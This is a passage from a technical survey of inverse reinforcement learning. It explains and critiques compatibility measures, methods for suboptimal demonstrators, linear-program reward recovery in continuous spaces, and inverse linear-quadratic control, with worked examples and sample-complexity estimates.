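$$\bar{\mathcal C}(r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r)-J(\pi^E;r).$$

$\bar{\mathcal C}(r)$ is zero exactly when $r$ is feasible. The learner now receives a reward $r$ and decides whether $\bar{\mathcal C}(r)$ is below a threshold $\Delta$, instead of outputting a set.

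Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the demonstrations or any particular reward. When it receives a reward, it estimates the best achievable return from the exploration data and the expert's return from the demonstrations, then subtracts. For a linear reward, the second estimate needs only the expert's average features, as in apprenticeship learning. In a linear MDP, with probability $1-\delta$, the estimated compatibility of every linear reward is within $\epsilon$ of the truth after

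$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \text{demonstrations and}\quad\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\Big)\ \text{episodes},$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and further logarithms. The number of states does not appear, so the guarantee holds for continuous state spaces. With 50 features, 20 steps and $\epsilon=0.5$, the leading terms come to 1.6 million demonstrations and 32 billion episodes. If the learner sets $\Delta=\epsilon$, it accepts every feasible reward, and anything else it accepts has a true shortfall of at most $2\epsilon$.

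For finite problems, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of exploration episodes is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They find the same worst-case rate for reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores first and must then be able to plan for any reward. Judging all rewards against an expert thus takes about as much exploration as preparing to plan for all of them, which is more than planning for one known reward requires.

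With the new target, an accepted reward may be far from every feasible one, as $(1,-1)$ is in the one-step task. It may also be a bad reward to plan with. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at $-1$, and who therefore always eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and $-1$ for the soup has a shortfall of 0.01. So does a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, $-1$ for the cake and 1 for the soup, but a planner that uses it will choose the soup. The feasible set also contains rewards that can lead to bad policies, such as the zero reward, but the expert's policy is still optimal under those rewards.

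Compatibility also depends on the reward's scale. A reward of $-1$ for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup has a shortfall of 2, but dividing the reward by 1,000 reduces the shortfall to 0.002 without changing any preference. A threshold therefore means little unless the candidates are on the same scale. Someone also has to supply the candidates, because CATY-IRL evaluates rewards but does not generate them.

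The 2025 paper obtains the same rates for suboptimal experts and adds an offline algorithm for finite problems, but leaves the offline case for linear MDPs open. The 2024 paper calls the linear MDP assumption too strong to apply consistently to real problems.

### Several suboptimal demonstrators

Thresholds of this kind are useful when nobody demonstrates the best behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies how much suboptimal experts add to an optimal one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal one. They assume finitely many states and actions, and they scale rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one over all pairs. Demonstrator $k$ has occupancy measure $d_k$ and comes with a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far she falls short of the best return. A reward $r$ survives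 if some function $v$ satisfies

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a]\ \text{ for all }s,a,\qquad(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[v(s_0)]-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for all }k.$$

The first condition makes $v$ at least as large as the optimal value function, so the second limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of optimal. Both conditions are linear, and a finite list of inequalities describes the whole set. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) derives the counterpart for one optimal expert with continuous states and actions, where the list of inequalities is infinite.

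Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of rewards can shrink but never grow. To see when it must shrink, let $Z$ be the set of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and consider the reward that equals $1/|Z|$ on $Z$ and 0 elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators earn the maximum under this reward, so it is in the set. A new demonstrator who spends a fraction $\alpha$ of her time outside $Z$ falls short of the maximum by $\alpha/|Z|$. If her declared bound is smaller than that, her constraint excludes this reward and the set shrinks.

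Kim and colleagues measure recovery by the largest shortfall of the unseen optimal policy, with occupancy measure $d^*$, under any surviving reward. They assume the declared bounds never exclude a reward in the target set. Their first theorem bounds the shortfall by $\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+\epsilon$, where $(d,\epsilon)$ is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and declared bounds. The bound is informative only if some average of the demonstrators is close to optimal.

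The second theorem does not require this closeness. Let $\tilde r$ be any reward under which $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$. Suppose there are a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, such that demonstrator $k$'s shortfall under $r'$ is at least $\epsilon_k-\delta$ and $\tilde r\cdot(d^*-d_k)>r'\cdot(d^*-d_k)$. Her shortfall under $\tilde r$ is that of $d^*$ plus $\tilde r\cdot(d^*-d_k)$, which is more than $\delta+(\epsilon_k-\delta)=\epsilon_k$, so her declared bound rules out $\tilde r$. If every such $\tilde r$ has a demonstrator who meets these conditions, the gap is at most $\delta$. The declared bounds therefore have to be nearly exact as well as valid.

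In the food example, a second demonstrator rules out some wrong rewards but not all of them. Let the true reward be 1 for the muffin and 0 for the rest. One demonstrator alternates between muffin and cake, another between muffin and soup, and both declare their exact shortfall of 0.5. The first demonstrator alone cannot exclude a reward of 1 for the cake, under which always eating the muffin falls short by 1. The second demonstrator excludes it, but a reward of 2/3 for the cake and 1/3 for the soup is consistent with both, so the gap falls only from 1 to 2/3. Even a gap of zero would leave the constant reward in the set, so Kim and colleagues select the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy.

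They tested this on 20 × 20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts. When each demonstrator knew a different single shortcut, the optimal policy's shortfall under the selected reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method that pools all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the selected reward and from 0.594 to 0.330 with the maximum-entropy method. All demonstrators had the same declared bound of 0.1, so the experiment did not test bounds that vary with each demonstrator's quality.

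The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic tasks with five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made incorrect calls with the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the learned model scored the correct response above one with at most one mistaken call. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% a constant reward would get. The recovery theorems do not cover this version, which replaces the exact constraints with penalties in a neural network's training loss. Kim and colleagues also do not prove that the training converges.

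## Finding one explaining reward in a continuous state space

CATY-IRL can judge a proposed reward in a continuous state space, but it does not find one. Two papers give algorithms that find a reward and prove that it explains the expert under certain conditions. Dexter and colleagues use an interval of states with finitely many actions, while Kamoutsi and colleagues let both states and actions be continuous. Like Ng and Russell, both write the optimality conditions as a linear program, so the learner never has to call a planner.

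### A margin for the expert's action

The first of these algorithms extends a method for finite problems from *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019). That method starts from Ng and Russell's inequalities for a reward $r$ that depends only on the state. For each state $i$ and each alternative action $a$, the transition law and the discount factor determine a vector $F_{ai}$. The expert's action is at least as good as $a$ in state $i$ exactly when $F_{ai}\cdot r\ge0$.

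If the origin lies inside the convex hull of these vectors, only the zero reward satisfies all the inequalities. If it lies outside, some reward makes the expert's action strictly better everywhere. If it lies on the boundary, non-zero rewards satisfy the inequalities, but each leaves some alternative tied with the expert's action. An arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities can then push the origin inside the hull, so no finite number of samples is enough.

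Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume a margin, which they call $\beta$-strict separability: some reward $r^*$ with $\lVert r^*\rVert_1=1$ satisfies $F_{ai}\cdot r^*\ge\beta>0$ for every state and every alternative. Their program computes the smallest reward that has a margin of 1 under the estimated vectors:

$$\min_r\lVert r\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat F_{ai}\cdot r\ge1\ \text{ for all }a,i.$$

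To prove that this works, suppose every entry of the estimates is within $\epsilon$ of its true value. Then $r^*/(\beta-\epsilon)$ satisfies the constraints, so the solution $\hat r$ has norm at most $1/(\beta-\epsilon)$. Replacing the estimated vectors with the true ones changes each margin by at most $\epsilon\lVert\hat r\rVert_1$, so the true margins are at least $1-\epsilon/(\beta-\epsilon)$, which is nonnegative if $\epsilon\le\beta/2$.

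If the agent can reach every state from the starting state in one step with probability at least $p$, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{64}{p\,\beta^2}\Big(\frac{(|S|-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)^2\log\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}$$

samples. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order $|S|^2\log(|S||A|)/\beta^2$. But $p$ can't exceed $1/|S|$, so the bound really grows at least like $|S|^3$. With 5 states, 5 actions, $\gamma=0.1$, $\beta=0.0032$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is at least 710 million. On 30 random problems of this size, the program found a correct reward almost every time once the number of samples reached the theoretical order. Ng and Russell's program did much worse with the same estimates.

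### Transition laws as infinite matrices

Dexter and colleagues use the interval $[-1,1]$ as the state space. The learner knows the expert's deterministic policy exactly and has a generative model, but doesn't know the transition law. As in the finite case, they label the actions so that the expert takes $a_1$ in every state. The reward again depends only on the state.

A table of transition probabilities is no longer possible, so they expand the transition densities in an orthonormal basis of functions $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, such as suitably scaled sines and cosines:

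$$P_a(s'\mid s)=\sum_{i,j}\phi_i(s')\,Z^{(a)}_{ij}\,\phi_j(s),\qquad r(s)=\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i(s).$$

The infinite matrix $Z^{(a)}$ now plays the part of the transition matrix. Because the basis is orthonormal, multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix for taking the two actions in succession. With

$$\mathcal F^{(a)}=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(Z^{(a_1)}\big)^t\big(Z^{(a_1)}-Z^{(a)}\big),$$

the number $\alpha^\top\mathcal F^{(a)}\phi(s)$ is the advantage of $a_1$ over $a$ in state $s$, divided by $\gamma$. The expert's policy is strictly optimal if and only if this number is positive for every state and every alternative.

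For a small example, let the state be the gap to the car behind, rescaled to $[-1,1]$. Whatever the current gap, the next gap has density $\tfrac12+0.4\sin\pi s'$ under the first action and $\tfrac12-0.4\sin\pi s'$ under the second. The expert's reward is $s$, so she always takes the first action. Two basis functions are enough here, $\phi_1=1/\sqrt2$ and $\phi_2=\sin\pi s$, and the matrices are

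$$Z^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.57&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.57&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The advantage works out as $0.8\,\alpha_2$, so every reward with a positive sine coefficient explains her.

To estimate $Z^{(a)}$, the learner draws $n$ states uniformly, samples one next state from each, and averages $2\phi_i(s')\phi_j(s)$ for the first $k$ basis functions. The factor of 2 cancels the uniform density of one half. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of each entry. Dexter and colleagues measure the error of the whole matrix by $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$, the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so each of the $k$ entries in a row must be accurate to $\epsilon/k$. This accuracy takes $n\ge(8k^2/\epsilon^2)\log(2k^2/\delta)$ samples. If the coefficients beyond the first $k$ contribute at most another $\epsilon$, the total error is at most $2\epsilon$.

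### From the matrix to a reward

The program has to guarantee a positive advantage at uncountably many states. Dexter and colleagues impose the constraint on a finite set $\bar S$ of $\lceil2/c\rceil$ points, chosen so that every state is within $c$ of one of them:

$$\min_\alpha\lVert\alpha\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\alpha^\top\hat{\mathcal F}^{(a)}\phi(\bar s)\ge1\ \text{ for all }\bar s\in\bar S,\ a\ne a_1.$$

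The proof relies on smoothness between the points. Let $\rho$ bound the slope of the advantage for every reward with $\lVert\alpha\rVert_1=1$, and let $\beta$ be the margin that some such reward achieves in every state. The argument for finite state spaces then still holds with one extra term, because the advantage can fall by at most $c\rho\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$ between a state and its nearest point. The method returns a correct reward if the error in $\mathcal F$ is below $(\beta-c\rho)/2$.

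Their main theorem puts the pieces together. It assumes $\beta>c\rho$, a small enough contribution from the coefficients beyond the first $k$, and $\lVert Z^{(a)}\rVert_\infty\le\Delta<1/(2\gamma)$ for every action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the program then returns a reward under which the expert's policy is strictly optimal, provided that

$$n\ge\max\Big\{32,\ \frac{8^3}{(\beta-c\rho)^2(\frac12-\gamma\Delta)^4}\Big\}\,k^2\log\frac{2k^2|A|}{\delta}.$$

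For fixed $\gamma$ and $\Delta$ this is of order $k^2\log(k/\delta)/(\beta-c\rho)^2$. The size $k$ of the representation has replaced the number of states.

In the gap example, $\beta=0.8$, $\Delta=1$, $k=2$, and $\rho$ can be arbitrarily small. For $\gamma=0.3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires 11.5 million samples per action, but a few dozen would be enough to see that the two actions lead to different average values of $\sin\pi s'$.

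With exact matrices, the program returns $1.25\sin\pi s$. This reward is correct in the theorem's sense, but it peaks at $s=0.5$ and is zero at $s=1$, the gap the expert likes best. If she later had to choose between an action that leads to gaps near 1 and one that leads to gaps near 0.5, she would take the first, but a planner using the learned reward would take the second.

### A limit on the discount factor

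The condition $\Delta<1/(2\gamma)$ excludes most problems of interest. Probabilities integrate to one, so if the basis contains the normalised constant function, the first row of every $Z^{(a)}$ is $(1,0,0,\dots)$, as in the example. Therefore $\Delta\ge1$, and the condition can only hold if $\gamma<\tfrac12$. At $\gamma=\tfrac12$, a reward ten steps away is discounted to about a thousandth of its value. The same limit applies in any other basis where the constant function has absolutely summable coefficients, because multiplying the row vector of those coefficients on the right by $Z^{(a)}$ leaves it unchanged. The finite version has no such limit, because the rows of a transition matrix sum to one and its powers therefore never grow.

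The supplement does not resolve this. There, Dexter and colleagues use a trigonometric basis whose first function is 1, not $1/\sqrt2$. The first entry of $Z^{(a)}$ is then $\tfrac12$, which seems to allow any $\gamma$ below 1, but the basis isn't orthonormal because the square of its first function integrates to 2. Multiplying matrices therefore no longer composes transitions. In the gap example, the two-step density would integrate to $\tfrac12$ instead of 1.

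The paper also derives the condition $\lVert Z^{(a)}\rVert_\infty<\Delta$ from smoothness, by requiring the sixth-order derivative $\partial^6P_a/\partial s'^3\partial s^3$ to be small enough. The gap example is a counterexample, because its densities don't depend on $s$, so this derivative is zero, but the norm is 1. The derivation also differentiates the series term by term, which requires the density and its derivatives to match at the two ends of the interval. That requirement is natural if the state is an angle, but not if it is a position on a road. A corollary with a simpler bound of order $\beta^{-3}\log(1/\beta\delta)$ assumes $\Delta<1/(4\gamma)$, which lowers the limit on $\gamma$ to one quarter.

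The limit comes from the proof, not the algorithm, and can mostly be relaxed. The error analysis only needs the true and estimated matrices to have norms below $1/\gamma$. The factor of 2 allows the estimated norm to exceed the true one, and more samples reduce the margin needed. Leaving out the constant function relaxes the limit further. The first row is the same for every action, so it cancels in $Z^{(a_1)}-Z^{(a)}$, and the learner can delete the first row and column of $Z^{(a_1)}$ before taking powers. Then only the remaining matrix needs a norm below $1/\gamma$. In the gap example nothing remains, so any $\gamma$ below 1 is allowed.

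Dexter and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet their theorem's condition on $\Delta$. It used random polynomial transition densities and three actions, with $\gamma=0.7$ and $\Delta=1.45$. The theorem requires $\Delta$ below $1/(2\gamma)\approx0.71$, and even the weaker condition requires it to be below $1/\gamma\approx1.43$. Over 240 trials per setting (the supplement gives 320), the logarithm of the failure rate still fell in proportion to $n/k^2$, as the theorem's formula predicts. This suggests that the algorithm doesn't need the condition. However, according to the supplement, the test for a correct reward used the estimated matrix $\hat{\mathcal F}$. Unless that is a misprint for $\mathcal F$, the evidence is weaker, because the trials mostly measured whether the program had a solution.

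### Experts who switch between actions

The margin causes a more serious problem, because strict optimality in every state is a strong requirement on an interval. Dexter and colleagues write that assuming $\beta$-separability does not make the algorithm less applicable, since every problem with a strictly optimal policy is separable for some $\beta$, but this argument covers only problems that already meet that requirement.

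Suppose the merging driver brakes if the gap is below 20 metres and accelerates if it is larger. Suppose also that, under each action, the distribution of the next gap changes continuously with the current one. The expected value of each action then changes continuously too. A fixed margin would require braking to be better by that margin just below 20 metres and accelerating to be better by it just above. The difference between their values is continuous and cannot jump like this, so the two actions are equally good at 20 metres under every reward that explains her behaviour.

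Labelling the driver's action $a_1$ on both sides of the point where she switches doesn't remove the tie. With continuous dynamics, the theorem therefore covers only experts who take the same action in every state, as the expert in the experiment did. The same relabelling is harmless in a finite state space, because no sequence of states converges to the switching point.

### Replacing the margin with a tolerance

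Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring only that the expert be nearly optimal. They assume that the state and action spaces are compact and that small changes in state or action have proportionally small effects on the reward and on expected next values. This Lipschitz condition allows deterministic dynamics, as long as the next state is a Lipschitz function of the current state and action. Deterministic dynamics have no transition density, so Dexter and colleagues' expansion does not exist for them.

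The method rests on the duality of linear programs. Planning means choosing an occupancy measure that satisfies the Bellman flow constraints and has the largest return. The dual program chooses a function $v$ of the state instead. Write

$$g(s,a)=v(s)-r(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a].$$

(Kamoutsi and colleagues work with costs, which reverses some signs.) For any policy $\pi$, the terms in $v$ telescope, and

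$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tg(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb E[v(s_0)]-J(\pi;r).$$

If $g\ge0$ everywhere, the left-hand side is never negative, so no policy can earn more than $\mathbb E[v(s_0)]$. If the left-hand side is also zero for the expert, she earns exactly that much and is optimal. Conversely, if she is optimal, the optimal value function $V^*$ satisfies both conditions. The second condition is complementary slackness, which means that $g$ can be positive only at state-action pairs the expert never visits. With $v=V^*$, $g(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards.

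A reward is $\varepsilon$-feasible if both conditions hold up to $\varepsilon$ for some $v$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tg(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad g(s,a)\ge-\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }s,a.$$

The expert then earns at least $\mathbb E[v(s_0)]-\varepsilon$, and no policy earns more than $\mathbb E[v(s_0)]+\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Her shortfall is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

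Kamoutsi and colleagues also prove the converse, so the $\varepsilon$-feasible rewards are exactly those whose (non)compatibility with the expert, as Lazzati and colleagues define it, is at most this number. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 101, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.01.

The driver who switches at 20 metres causes no difficulty here, since $g$ may be zero for two actions at once. The expert may also randomise or base her actions on her whole history, because the conditions involve only her discounted averages.

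### What the normalisation removes

The zero reward is still feasible. To exclude it, Kamoutsi and colleagues add the constraint

$$\int g(s,a)\,ds\,da=1,$$

which requires some actions to be worse than others. They prove that no constant reward satisfies it. If $r$ is a constant $C$, then $v=C/(1-\gamma)$, and $g$ is zero.

The proof tacitly assumes that the starting distribution covers the whole state space. Suppose the driver never starts on the hard shoulder and can't reach it, but every action there would lead back to the road. Take the zero reward, and let $v$ be zero on the road and positive on the shoulder. Then $g$ is zero wherever the expert goes and positive on the shoulder, so the zero reward passes the test after rescaling $v$.

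Even with full coverage, the constraint doesn't remove potential shaping. Adding $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$ to the reward and $\Phi$ to $v$ leaves $g$ unchanged. The normalisation therefore excludes rewards that are pure shaping, such as a constant, but allows every shaped version of a reward that satisfies the constraint. In the earlier two-state example, the original and shaped rewards both have $g=0.5$ for staying in A and $g=1.5$ for moving in B. Both satisfy the constraint once divided by 2 (with a sum in place of the integral), so the normalisation doesn't rule out the reward that fails at the barrier.

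The paper also shows that for every $\varepsilon$-feasible reward there is a feasible reward under which the policy planned with the $\varepsilon$-feasible reward loses at most $\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ compared with the expert. This does not limit the harm, because the result uses the feasible set without the normalisation. That set contains the zero reward, under which no policy loses anything, so the statement is true of every policy.

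### Sampling the constraints

To make the problem computable, Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict $r$ and $v$ to linear combinations of given features. They limit the sum of the absolute values of each function's weights to at most $\theta$. The program minimises $\varepsilon$ over the weights, subject to the two conditions and the normalisation. If the features can represent the expert's reward and value function exactly, the smallest $\varepsilon$ is zero.

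If they can't, the paper bounds the smallest $\varepsilon$ by a constant times the two approximation errors, measured in a norm that includes slopes. The constant is at least 120,000 for $\gamma=0.99$, features bounded by 1 and a state-action space of unit volume, so an approximation error of 0.001 allows an $\varepsilon$ of 120. In practice, the learner can check the $\varepsilon$ the program achieves and treat a large value as a sign that it needs more features.

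The program still has one constraint for each of infinitely many state-action pairs. Dexter and colleagues handled this with a grid. Kamoutsi and colleagues use the scenario approach, which draws $N$ pairs at random and imposes the constraint only at those pairs. By a 2008 theorem of Campi and Garatti, if the program has $q$ unknowns and $N$ is about $(q+\log(1/\delta))/\eta$, up to logarithmic factors, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the solution violates the constraint only on a set of pairs with probability at most $\eta$.

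The Lipschitz assumption limits how large a rare violation can be. Let $L$ bound the slope of $g$. If $g$ falls more than $\epsilon$ below its allowed minimum at some point, it is also below the minimum everywhere within distance $\epsilon/L$. If every ball of that radius has probability greater than $\eta$, no such point can exist. Choosing $\eta$ so that this holds gives the theorem that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned reward is $(\hat\varepsilon_N+\epsilon)$-feasible, where $\hat\varepsilon_N$ is the optimal value of the sampled program.

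This guarantee is about rewards in a continuous space with function approximation, and it predates Zhang and colleagues' summary. It allows experts to switch actions and $\gamma$ to be close to 1, so it is a stronger counterexample to that summary than Dexter and colleagues' theorem. However, the guarantee is for a nearly feasible reward, not the expert's own.

Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the program on a control problem with one state variable $x$ and one action variable $a$, both between −10 and 10. The state moves to $-1.5x+a$ plus noise, the true cost is $x^2+a^2$, and $\gamma=0.99$. The learner had nine cost features and three value features. In 1,000 runs, the proportion of learned costs that satisfied the guarantee rose with $N$, and far fewer samples than the theorem requires were enough. As $N$ grew, the expert's performance under the average learned cost approached the best possible.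 These results concern feasibility, so they don't show whether the nine cost coefficients approached the true ones.

### Demonstrations and a simulator

So far the learner has known the transition law and the expert's discounted averages. In the paper's last theorem, it has only $m$ recorded trajectories and a generative model. The learner replaces the expert's averages with averages over these trajectories, the starting distribution with sampled starting states, and the expected next value at each of the $N$ pairs with an average over sampled next states.

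The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of cost features $n_c$ but not with the dimension of the space. For features bounded by 1, the theorem asks for

$$m\ge\frac{8\,\theta^2n_c\ln(8n_c/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}.$$

It also requires $\theta>1/(1-\gamma)$ if the space has unit volume. With nine features, $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this means more than five trillion demonstrations. Most of that number comes from a loose analysis. The cost weights in the sampled program are nonnegative and sum to one, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to each feature separately gives the same accuracy with 58 million demonstrations.

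The program uses those constraints on the weights instead of the integral normalisation, but the proof still uses the integral, so the theorem's bound in terms of approximation error doesn't quite apply to the program as stated. The version with the program's own $\hat\varepsilon$ is safer because it includes no bound on $\hat\varepsilon$ itself. In the experiment, the learner without the transition law needed many more sampled pairs to reach the same confidence as the learner with it.

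### The cost of extra dimensions

Both methods require much more computation with the driver's four state variables. In Dexter and colleagues' method, a covering set with spacing $c$ has on the order of $(2/c)^d$ points in $d$ dimensions, and products of $k$ basis functions per dimension give $k^d$ functions. In Kamoutsi and colleagues' method, the probability of a ball of radius $\epsilon/L$ shrinks like $(\epsilon/L)^D$, where $D$ counts state and action dimensions together, and $N$ grows in inverse proportion to that probability.

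With uniform sampling from a unit cube, $\epsilon/L=0.05$, $\delta=0.05$ and the 13 unknowns of the control experiment, the explicit formula that Kamoutsi and colleagues use gives about 158,000 sampled pairs for one state variable and one action. For the merging driver, with four state variables and a continuous pedal, it gives 25 billion. The 25 billion figure assumes that the same 12 features would still be adequate, which is unlikely.

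Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a family of finite problems in which the expert's action always leads to a uniformly random state. The alternative action differs between problems, and the reward that explains the expert in one problem fails in all the others. To find a correct reward, the learner must identify which problem it faces, which takes on the order of $|S|\log|S|$ samples. On a grid of a hundred million cells, that is about two billion samples, leaving out constants. The bound doesn't carry over directly to smooth problems, where neighbouring cells behave alike. But a finite problem with $d$ variables of $|S|$ values each can encode any problem with $|S|^d$ states, so Dexter and colleagues think it unlikely that any method avoids exponential growth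 without further assumptions.

They propose one such assumption. Suppose the state splits into blocks of at most $q$ variables, and under each action the blocks move independently:

$$P_a(s'\mid s)=\prod_jP_a\big(s'^{(j)}\mid s^{(j)}\big).$$

If a reward $r^{(j)}$ makes the expert's action optimal within each block, the sum of these rewards makes it optimal overall, because the expected value splits into the same sum. The number of points needed then grows exponentially with $q$ but only linearly with the number of blocks. For example, suppose one switch heats ten rooms whose temperatures don't affect one another, and the expert always leaves it on. With $c=0.1$, ten separate problems need 200 points in total, while a single ten-dimensional problem needs about $10^{13}$.

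This works only if the expert's action is best for each room separately, so it fails if heating one room is worth overheating another. The learned reward is also a sum of terms that each depend on a single block. If the driver's car and the other car are separate blocks, no such sum can penalise their being in the same place at the same time, so the product structure excludes the most obvious reward for merging.

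Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest reducing the computation differently, by sampling constraints where the expert goes, but they leave this to future research. The difficulty is that their proof bounds the expert's shortfall only if $g$ does not fall far below zero anywhere that the best policy for the learned reward goes. That policy may visit states the expert never visits, and a sample drawn from her behaviour would contain no constraints there.

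## Linear-quadratic control: recovering a quadratic cost

If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the inverse problem has explicit answers in continuous spaces and needs neither a grid nor sampled constraints. Control engineers call this model the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The state $x$ is a vector of $n$ numbers, the action $u$ is a vector of $m$ numbers, and the agent minimises a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed:

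$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\sum_{t\ge0}\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big).$$

The matrix $Q$ determines the penalty for deviating from the target state, and $R$ determines the penalty for acting. The penalty for a deviation cannot be negative, and the penalty for any non-zero action must be positive.

Suppose the best achievable cost from the next state onwards is $x^\top Px$. The agent then picks $u$ to minimise $u^\top Ru+(Ax+Bu)^\top P(Ax+Bu)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a linear policy,

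$$u=-Kx,\qquad K=(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

Putting this action back leaves another quadratic function of $x$, so $P$ has to satisfy the Riccati equation

$$P=Q+A^\top PA-A^\top PBK.$$

This is the Bellman equation, but the unknown is a symmetric matrix with $n(n+1)/2$ entries instead of a function on a continuum.

### A gain and its inverse

Let $x$ be the difference between the actual gap to the car ahead and the gap the driver prefers, and let $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ with cost $qx^2+ru^2$. The Riccati equation becomes $p^2=q(r+p)$, and the gain is $K=p/(r+p)$. With $q=0.5$ and $r=1$, the solution is $p=1$ and $K=0.5$, so the driver halves the difference at every step.

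Going backwards, a learner who observes $K$ can solve for $p=rK/(1-K)$ and then

$$\frac qr=\frac{K^2}{1-K}.$$

For $K=0.5$ the ratio is 0.5, so the weights $(0.5,1)$ and $(5,10)$ fit equally well. If the pedal becomes half as effective, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+0.5u_t$, both pairs give a new optimal gain of 0.59, while a cloned policy would keep the gain at 0.5.

The inversion magnifies errors in the gain. A learner who measures the gain as 0.55 instead of 0.5 gets a ratio of 0.67, so a 10% error in the gain becomes a 34% error in the ratio. Near $K=0.9$, a 1% error in the gain changes the ratio by about 11%.

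Potential shaping does not appear here because the cost has the form $qx^2+ru^2$, which has no $xu$ term. Shaping with $\Phi(x)=sx^2$ would introduce one by adding $sx^2-s(x+u)^2=-2sxu-su^2$.

### When is a control law optimal?

In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Kalman asked when a given linear control law is optimal for some quadratic cost. For one input and continuous time, he showed that a stable control law is optimal in this sense if and only if its return difference, $1+K(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B$, has absolute value at least 1 at every frequency $\omega$.

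For the unstable system $\dot x=x+u$, the feedback $u=-Kx$ brings the state back to zero for any gain $K>1$. The squared magnitude of the return difference is $(\omega^2+(K-1)^2)/(\omega^2+1)$, so Kalman's criterion requires $K\ge2$. Inverting the Riccati equation gives the same condition, since $q=r(K^2-2K)$ is negative for gains between 1 and 2, so no admissible cost makes them optimal.

The driver can fail the corresponding test in discrete time by overcorrecting. With $K=1.2$ she turns a deviation of 1 into $-0.2$, which is stable, but the formula gives $q/r=-7.2$. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) handles such gains by adding a cross term between state and action to the cost. But the cross term also allows the cost $\lVert u+Kx\rVert^2$, which makes any gain $K$ optimal under any dynamics. Like the reward $\log\pi$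 for a soft-optimal expert, this cost contains no information beyond the policy.

For the standard cost, Nguyen and Dao fix $R$ in advance and estimate $K$ and the closed-loop matrix $A-BK$ by least squares. With all three fixed, the optimality conditions are linear in $P$ and $Q$, so a semidefinite program can find a $Q$ that satisfies them. If the estimates are exact, any solution reproduces the expert's gain, so the method is guaranteed to recover a feasible cost. When there are fewer independent inputs than states, the conditions have infinitely many solutions.

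### Fewer inputs than states

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, work out exactly what remains undetermined over an infinite horizon. They set $R=I$, which fixes the scale, and assume that $A$ is invertible, that $B$ has full column rank, and that the inputs can steer the state anywhere (controllability). They also assume that the costed part of the state reveals the rest (observability). Two cost matrices $Q$ and $Q'$ then give the same gain if and only if some symmetric matrix $S$ satisfies

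$$SB=0,\qquad Q'-Q=S-A^\top SA,$$

with $Q'$ and $P+S$ both positive semidefinite. This is potential shaping with $\Phi(x)=x^\top Sx$, restricted to potentials whose next value the current action can't affect.

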